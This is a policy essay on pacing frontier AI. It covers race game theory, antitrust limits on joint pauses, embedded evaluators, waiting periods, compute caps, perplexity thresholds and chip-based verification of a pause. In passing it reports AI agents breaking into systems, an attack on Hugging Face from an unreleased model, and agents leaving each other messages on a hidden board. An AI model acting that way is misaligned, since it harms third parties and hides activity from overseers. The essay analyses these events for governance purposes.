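Slow procedures can also protect people from abuse of power. The president has acted faster than any other official in American AI policy, mainly through orders and agreements rather than new statutes. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that a president has no authority to cancel state laws. A president with the power to block a state's safety rule quickly could also move quickly to punish an AI company he disliked. Amodei wants the government to be able to stop dangerous models, but only for four specific risks and with protections against political favouritism.

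This argument is weaker for laws that limit companies, since a slow legislature leaves the companies' power unchecked. It also supports delays caused by public hearings and appeals better than delays caused by understaffed regulators, because hearings and appeals protect people against arbitrary decisions.

### How well the tools for faster rules have worked

Delegated powers let an agency change some details of a law after the legislature has set its aims. Euronews (2026) quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, as saying that these powers let the Commission add risky technologies to the AI Act. The Commission can, for example, extend the list of high-risk uses and change the amount of computing power above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks.

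But EU treaties allow the Commission to change only "non-essential elements" of a law in this way. After apps for making fake nude pictures spread, lawmakers had to amend the Act itself to ban the apps. The Omnibus also removed three of the Commission's powers to issue binding rules on details and left more to guidance and voluntary codes. More than 180 organisations had signed the code on labelling AI-made content by August 2026. Companies can sign a code quickly, but signing is poor evidence that they comply.

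Technical standards are meant to save lawmakers from writing engineering details into a statute. In the EU, a company that follows an official harmonised standard can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Standards are also easier to revise than an act of parliament. So far, though, they have slowed the AI Act, because they were late and lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties partly for that reason. Legal 500 notes that the new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are finished. That puts more pressure on the people writing them, but if the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them or lawmakers will have to grant another delay.

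Expiry dates force a legislature to reconsider a law, but it may still keep most of the powers. Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Some AI proposals instead use expiry dates to limit how long Congress may stop the states from legislating. Under a three-year freeze, a state that discovered a new danger in the first month could still have to wait 35 months to pass a law against it.

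Incident reports help regulators, who can't write rules about failures they never hear of. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), and California, New York and Illinois also have reporting duties. It is too early to tell whether these reports lead to better rules, but the incidents of 2026 give some idea of what a reporting deadline would have changed.

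If every company had been required to report incidents within 15 days of discovering them, the period in Utah's failed bill, OpenAI and Anthropic would both have met the deadline when they disclosed their agents' break-ins in July. Nearly all of Anthropic's delay came before it discovered the break-ins, when no reporting duty could have helped. The rule could have sped up disclosure of the message board that OpenAI's agents used, which staff found around 26 May but the company did not disclose until August. A regulator would have known about it by 10 June, a month before the attack, provided that the law counted agents leaving messages for one another as an incident.

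## Why companies and countries do not slow down alone

A company that wants more time for safety can slow down without waiting years for a law. OpenAI and Anthropic each did so in 2026, for days or weeks. A much longer slowdown looks riskier to a company because its rivals could use the time to get ahead.

### A game with two developers

Suppose developers A and B are racing to build a very powerful system, and each can be careful or fast. The winner gets 100 points and the loser gets nothing, unless the winner causes a disaster, which leaves both with nothing. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is fast, it wins nine times in ten. The chance of disaster is 5 per cent if the winner was careful and 30 per cent if it was fast. Each developer's average score is 100 times its chance of winning times its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins.

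| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 47.5, B 47.5 | A 9.5, B 63 |
| A is fast | A 63, B 9.5 | A 35, B 35 |

A does better by going fast whether B is careful (63 points against 47.5) or fast (35 against 9.5). The same is true for B, so both go fast and get 35 points each, although each would get 47.5 if both were careful.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies in July. More than 1,200 employees of these companies had signed a petition asking the US government to back an international system for slowing AI. They said "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone.

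If speed is more dangerous, and a fast winner causes a disaster half the time, A gets 45 points by racing against a careful B and 47.5 by being careful too. But if A expects B to go fast, it does better by going fast too, which gets it 25 points instead of 9.5. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and what each developer does depends on what it expects the other to do. In this example, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once a fast winner's risk of disaster passes 47 per cent. A developer would be careful whatever its rival did only if that risk passed 81 per cent.

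The difference matters because proof that its rivals have slowed down is enough to make a company do the same in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where it would gain by breaking its promise once it knew the others were keeping theirs. Anthropic described something like a stag hunt in June. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the company as expecting that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. He also recalls the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute asked all AI companies to pause large training runs for six months. It drew tens of thousands of signatures, but no company paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow, though the outcome fits a prisoner's dilemma as well as a stag hunt.

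### How the number of rivals and their knowledge change the risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between any number of teams, each of which chooses exactly how careful to be. The model has four main quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. When µ is high, skill decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners.
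- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

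In the simplest case no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team gives up a small amount of safety, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in n. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n)

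Safety is capped at 1, the level at which a team takes full precautions. Below that cap, doubling the number of teams halves the safety each one chooses.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
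|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, the leader always wins, and it chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e. The leader can take full precautions when its lead is large, but it takes hardly any when the second team is close behind.

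More teams usually mean more risk. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

Companies can see from public test scores how close their rivals are, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model this knowledge is dangerous. But companies also need to know about one another before they can trust an agreement to slow down, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes such agreements harder.

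The percentages depend on the model's assumptions. It assumes a single race with one winner, and leaves out customers, laws and agreements. It also assumes that every precaution slows a developer down and that only the winner can cause a disaster. But the 2026 attack on Hugging Face came mostly from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a developer's AI can do harm without the developer winning the race. Precautions can also help a company commercially, since few customers want an agent that ignores its instructions. And real developers choose how fast to go many times, so each can punish a rival for speeding up by speeding up later. That threat works only while both expect the competition to continue. If they think one more AI model could decide the race, they have little reason to hold back.

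### A race or ordinary competition?

In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, welcomed the same closeness between companies. "We're blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), and he was pleased that one lab's model overtook another's on some benchmark every week. In most industries competition should work this way, bringing customers lower prices and better products.

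The gaps between companies are small. People in the industry often say the leading American developers are months apart, and Epoch AI has estimated that open-weight models are about four months behind the best models. If time horizons double every four months, a model four months behind can do tasks about half as long as the best models can.

Companies also kept going when their rivals stopped. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, 9to5Google reported, the day before OpenAI resumed the training it had paused. Anthropic later delayed a training run, which gives Google more time to improve its models. This does not show that Google took less care because its competitors had stopped. It first offered Argon only to a limited group, and a company that had planned a release for months would probably go ahead with it anyway.

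The leader in AI has changed often, which suggests that being first has not yet brought a decisive advantage. That could change if AI begins to speed up its own development, because a leader could then turn a four-month lead into a much larger one. Otherwise, followers have a better chance of catching up. It is unclear from Anthropic's evidence which will happen, so companies may race for a decisive lead that none of them can gain.

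Even ordinary competition can make companies too careless, because others bear some of the harm they cause. Hugging Face, for example, had to rebuild machines after an attack that began in another company's test. A minimum safety standard could reduce this problem without any agreement on how fast to develop AI. A winner-takes-all race is harder to slow, because developers that meet the standard would still gain from moving faster than the rest. The events of 2026 clearly show close competition, but it is much less clear that they show a winner-takes-all race.

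### The case for speed

People who want fast progress point first to what AI could do for the sick. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for slower development but makes this case as strongly as most opponents of a slowdown. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

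Much of the American economy also depends on expectations about AI. According to Axios, shares tied to AI make up roughly 40 per cent of the stock market's value, and a record third of American wealth depends on them. Slowing AI development could therefore hurt even people who have never used a chatbot. This is a reason to expect resistance, but it does not show that AI will deliver the benefits investors expect.

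The security argument is that AI's dangers depend on who builds it. If careful developers slow down, a less careful company or an authoritarian government may take the lead. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" partly for this reason. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks.

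President Trump takes much the same view. He said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). But his government accepts some control. In December the Justice Department said it would prosecute criminal misuse of AI, though it would not act as a "general regulator" (Smalley, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, 2026).

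Nvidia, which sells most of the advanced chips used to train AI, has objected to two of the main ideas for managing the race. In May 2025 its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, called American limits on chip exports to China "a failure", saying they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. The next month he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, and argued that developers make AI safe by working in the open. Nvidia earns more when it can sell to China and when AI companies keep expanding. This is a reason to check Huang's claims, though it does not make them wrong.

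### How much safety a lead can buy

Supporters of pacing reply that being ahead is valuable partly because the leader can slow down without falling behind. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader becomes more careful as its lead grows, which gives this reply some support.

But a small lead allows only a small delay. If the leader is four months ahead and halves its speed while the follower carries on as before, the follower catches up after eight months, by which time the leader has delayed its own progress by four. The leader could instead stop completely for four months, but the delay would be the same. Any longer delay would put it behind. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, which would require a much larger lead or rivals who slow down too. This calculation is too pessimistic if followers progress mainly by copying the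 leader, because they would then slow down with it.

Amodei wants to protect the American lead with export controls while the United States and China negotiate about safety. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened those controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt.

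Evidence on whether such controls work is mixed. Bessent said, according to AsiaOne, that Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under licence, because they are trying to build their own. That fits Huang's warning. But Bessent, who has an interest in saying that the policy works, also thinks the Chinese are "probably many years behind" in chips. If he is right, the controls may hold back Chinese AI for some time even if they encourage Chinese chipmakers.

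Rivals also share an interest in avoiding a system that no one can stop. After the Hugging Face attack, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The damage would reach China as well as the United States. This shared danger gives both countries a reason to cooperate on preventing accidents, even though neither is content to let the other lead.

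### What the US-China talks have produced

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping then met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both sides, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI".

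In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In the same speech he warned against "illusions" about their differences, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His wording leaves the scope unclear, because he referred once to "any military decisions" and later only to major military operations. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found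 no major breakthrough. Earlier that week, China had threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule.

The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but it needs rules to be useful. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. The two countries would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share. He thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects the two countries to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

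The United States has no comprehensive federal duty of the kind Triolo describes, so the US government may have nothing to report if a company doesn't notice what its agents have done or keeps quiet about it. The channel could still prevent one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack.

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow AI development. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which gives it little reason to accept a limit that would keep it in second place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

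### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

American companies that agreed to slow down together could also violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, which means that companies cannot defend them by showing a good purpose. These usually include agreements to limit output, and a joint pause could look like one because the companies would be agreeing to develop and sell fewer new models.

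Safety may not be a defense even under the rule of reason. Felstead cites a Supreme Court case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Court rejected this as an attack on "the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. Even so, the companies' lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by state attorneys general, whom the federal government does not control.

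The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger.

| Arrangement | Legal risk, according to Felstead | Likely effect on a race |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Small, since rivals can carry on |
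| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still holds back another | Larger, if the auditor can check compliance |
| Companies sign a formal agreement to pause | High, because they promise one another to limit supply | Potentially largest |

Commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to last, but they also make it easier to prove in court that an illegal agreement exists. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, suggests that companies would face less legal risk if they invested together in safety research while each set its own timetable. That would improve safety methods but do little to stop the race.

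AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Officials suspect that the companies also want protection from competition. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, says legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

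Kanter is probably right about most technical cooperation, such as warning competitors about a security flaw. In 2014 the two agencies that enforce competition law said that such warnings were unlikely to cause legal problems. But their statement doesn't clearly cover agreements about how fast to develop AI or when to release it, which are the ones that could slow a race.

The government could clarify antitrust law without granting an exemption. The Justice Department can review a proposed agreement and say whether it intends to challenge it, and the agencies could publish guidance on pauses. Most of the unnamed experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reject a formal exemption, but many would welcome guidance. One warns that industries have long used safety as a pretext for limiting competition. Guidance would leave some risk, since private companies and states could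 still sue.

Congress could remove most of the problem by requiring every frontier developer to stop at the same capability thresholds. As Felstead points out, companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring with one another. But an American law could not make Chinese developers stop, so Congress would still have to decide how much of America's lead to risk.

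## Proposals for slowing AI development or strengthening defences

Amodei wants Congress to bind every frontier developer at once. In September he proposed three steps for pacing AI. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments and their AI companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the United States would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. On 30 November he added five principles for a law, which Mynavi News lists:

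1. Frontier developers assess a new model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally and when they release it. They also make serious incidents public.
2. A government agency, or a tester it licenses, tests and audits the models. The agency can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with access close to an employee's.
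4. Developers wait 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve its successors, and the agency can extend the wait.
5. Models that reach set levels of capability must meet matching safety standards, and the agency can stop those that don't.

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone much, and he compares research on their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He expects researchers to learn far more from today's models.

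Other people have proposed limits on computing power, a ceiling on how intelligent AI may become, and an international halt.

| Proposal | Who acts | Trigger | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Companies admit outside assessors | None, as access is continuous | Evaluators publish what they could and could not see |
| Enforced capability thresholds | A public agency blocks training, use or release | A model reaches a set level without the required safeguards | Tests by the agency or licensed testers |
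| Waiting period | A developer keeps a new model out of capability research | The model is much more capable than earlier ones | Evaluators inspect records of the model's use |
| Limit on computing power | Governments cap training runs or groups of chips | A run or group exceeds a set size | Chip registers and inspections |
| OpenAI's evolving limit | Developers stop at an agreed level | An agreed score on perplexity and other tests | OpenAI names no verifier |
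| Verified pause or ban | Governments stop frontier development together | An agreement or law takes effect | Inspections in each other's countries |

### Evaluators inside the companies

Most of the other proposals depend on embedded evaluators, because outsiders can't see what a company trains or how it uses its unreleased models. Amodei borrows the idea from banking, where some supervisors work alongside bank staff. He says in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to.

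Evaluators have so far had partial access to AI companies' models and systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited chains of thought. Anthropic went further in October, giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

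Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. NDTV also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets.

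METR's November assessment of Anthropic's progress was an early test of the redaction rule. METR could tell readers what kinds of evidence Anthropic had removed, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence. They are still better off than if they had only Anthropic's judgement. However, thezvi thinks the companies have fallen short of the employee-like access they promised.

Evaluators could also fail because there are too few of them. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." They can look at only a tiny sample of what Anthropic's agents do. He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of procedure.

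The companies also choose who examines them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially, which removes one motive for being lenient. But a company could still decline to invite back an evaluator it found too critical. A public agency could solve this by assigning the evaluators.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" safety is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. More access would not help with this problem. An evaluator can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, or kept a model out of research for 14 days, but confirming that the model is safe is much harder.

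### An agency that can stop a model

Under Amodei's principles, a public agency would make the decisions that companies now make under their own safety frameworks. The risk assessments he proposes would achieve little if the agency lacked that power. thezvi likes the published risk reports, which he thinks often embarrass the companies, but he can't see how to write a reporting requirement that a reluctant company couldn't game.

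The power to block a model creates its own dangers. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who would control it.

That goes a little too far, since Amodei does want clear procedures, a short list of risks that justify intervention and protections against political favouritism. A good law could also require the agency to give its reasons in writing, let companies appeal to a court within days, and have more than one licensed tester examine the evidence. These rules would make it harder to punish a company the government dislikes. They would do less to stop the agency from approving a favoured company's dangerous model, because that company would not appeal.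 Embedded evaluators who can publish their findings might help in that case.

Le Pogam also predicts that the largest companies, which can afford many lawyers, would shape the rules and "close the club" behind them. Amodei's principles apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up that builds products on someone else's model would not have to comply. But a new developer would face the full cost of compliance just as it began to threaten the leaders. Charging for tests in proportion to revenue would reduce that disadvantage. It would also help if the agency set the thresholds using its own tests rather than ones designed by the leading companies.

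Some work would probably move abroad. An American law could cover foreign companies that sell in the United States, but not those that train and use their models elsewhere. Amodei proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protecting model weights from theft and acting against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a rival's. These measures could slow foreign developers, but Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker. If an agency held models back for longer than that, the United States would probably lose its lead.

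Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* describes such a law as more likely under the new Democratic majority in Congress, but President Trump could still veto it.

### A waiting period before a model helps build its successor

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Without a wait, a model could start helping to build its successor the day its own training ends, before people have had time to study the model.

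Anthropic is trying a shorter version itself. It will not use any newly trained model that advances the frontier for capability research for 14 days, though the model may do safety and security work once the company has cleared it for internal use. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that this is much less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone. He says the company may lengthen the wait over time.

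Suppose that one generation of models takes four months, or 120 days, to develop, and that all work on the next generation stops during the wait. Then

pace = 120 / (120 + w)

where w is the length of the wait in days. A 14-day wait cuts the pace to about 90 per cent of what it was, 60 days to about 67 per cent and 90 days to about 57 per cent. If time horizons double once per generation, a 90-day wait would lengthen the doubling time from four months to seven, which is roughly the rate METR first reported in 2025.

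The real effect would be smaller because the work doesn't stop. Researchers can keep using the previous model, run experiments and prepare data. Let f be the speed of research with the old model as a share of its speed with the new one. In w days of waiting the company then gets through f × w days' worth of work, so

pace = 120 / (120 + (1 − f) × w)

| Wait | Pace if all work stops (f = 0) | Pace if f = 0.5 | Pace if f = 0.8 |
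|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 60 days | 67% | 80% | 91% |
| 90 days | 57% | 73% | 87% |

Anthropic has not published a value for f. METR estimated that the pace of the company's progress roughly doubled over about a year. If AI caused the whole increase and three generations of models contributed equally, each new model would speed up research by about a quarter, so f would be about 0.8. On that rough guess, Anthropic's 14-day wait slows the company by only about 2 per cent, and even the longest wait Amodei recommends would slow it by 13 per cent.

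The waiting period would slow development only slightly now, but a great deal under recursive self-improvement, with AI doing most of the research. Without a wait, if each model could build a better successor in ten days, a year would allow 36 cycles. With a 60-day wait, the older model could go on building new ones, but no new model could join the research until its own 60 days had passed, so improvements could build on one another only about five or six times a year.

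A company could try to avoid the rule by splitting one large improvement into several, each too small to trigger a wait. The agency could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a full wait.

The exemption for safety work is harder to police, because a training method that makes a model more obedient may also make it more useful, and a company could describe much of its ordinary research as safety work. The exemption is still valuable, because a new model may be very good at safety work. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* cites a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers in a similar time.

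For now, the wait also applies only to Anthropic. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It also reports that Logan Kilpatrick, a Google manager, spoke in September of "early signs of recursive self-improvement" at the company.

### Limits on computing power

A government could limit the size of a training run, or the number of chips anyone may connect without supervision. These limits depend on measuring computing power, which is easier than measuring how dangerous a model is. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make, and a large data centre uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide.

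One of the strictest proposals is a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, published in November 2025. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. It would also require supervision of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022.

These two limits are consistent with each other. An H100 does perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second during training, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day, so a run of 10^24 calculations takes roughly 29,000 chip-days. Sixteen chips would need about five years to finish it, but 10,000 would need only three days. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor large data centres continuously, because an annual visit would come far too late.

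A fixed limit also loses its effect as researchers find more efficient methods. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After two years at that rate, a permitted run could achieve what used to take eight times as much computing power. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also objects to relying on computing power alone, because efficiency gains seem to be a large part of the present acceleration.

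Governments could lower the limit every year, but each reduction would affect more ordinary users of chips, such as universities. MIRI's draft would also restrict some research into more efficient methods, so that developers could not use them to get around the limit. But inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can find out what researchers are studying.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

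A few hours after Amodei's proposal, OpenAI published an essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. In it, OpenAI calls for "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more intelligent than people, may exceed human intelligence. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if people could no longer understand it. The limits would rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

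Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first set would concern monitorability, or whether people can still follow what a model is doing. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, and admits it is not a natural position for him.

To set the thresholds, OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other tests. A language model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity measures how well it did:

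log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would score 0, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the scores of the company's models on a collection of its own code. The last column below converts each score into a typical probability for the correct token (a geometric mean), assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

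| Model or milestone | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Small changes in the score have come with large changes in what the models can do. Pachocki says nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and that he doesn't know what to expect at 0.7. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before passing it, such as a better way to monitor models than reading their chains of thought.

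He acknowledges perplexity's weaknesses as a measure. Scores are hard to compare between companies because each trains on different data and tests on different text. Microsoft's AI chief objects on the same grounds, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and researchers at Google DeepMind point out that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

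Pachocki's most serious caveat is that perplexity misses progress made after pre-training, including chain-of-thought reasoning. thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores despite being released almost three years apart. In METR's tests, the time horizon grew about sixtyfold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which came out before GPT-5.2. A limit based only on perplexity would have allowed almost all of that growth, so OpenAI would have to rely heavily on its "other evaluations".

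Finally, nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach, because part of any text is unpredictable. Pachocki expects that as models approach that floor, smaller improvements in perplexity will bring larger gains in intelligence. If the limit moved in equal steps, each step would then allow a larger jump in capability than the last.

Using perplexity as a limit would also change companies' incentives. They now have every reason to improve the score, but if a better score meant having to stop, a company could make its model predict the test text slightly worse without making it less capable elsewhere. An agency could make that harder by keeping a large, varied test text secret. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that outsiders can't currently check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code, and that OpenAI's essay doesn't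 say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei has welcomed the measure but wants the law to set the thresholds, whereas OpenAI describes standards that developers would share. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether rivals and developers of open-weight models would accept such a cap. If they refused, an agreement would mostly slow the companies that joined it.

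### How countries could verify a pause

Anthropic raised the idea of a verified global slowdown in June 2026. According to Scientific American, the company gave few details but pointed to agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that Anthropic was serious about the idea.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty offers some encouragement for an AI agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under it and let each other's inspectors into their sites. An AI agreement would be harder to verify, because missiles are large and easy to count, while a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Proposals for verifying one therefore concentrate on AI chips.

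Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one method:

1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a large secret stock.
2. Each chip occasionally stores a record of the weights of the model it is training.
3. The developer keeps a full account of every large training run.
4. Inspectors take a random sample of chips and check that the stored records match the account, partly by repeating short pieces of the training.

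The sample can be small. If a country has a million registered chips and uses 1 per cent of them for a forbidden run, inspectors who check 300 chips at random have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one that was used in the run. But checking registered chips cannot reveal a run on unregistered ones, and governments would first have to register the millions of chips that companies have already bought.

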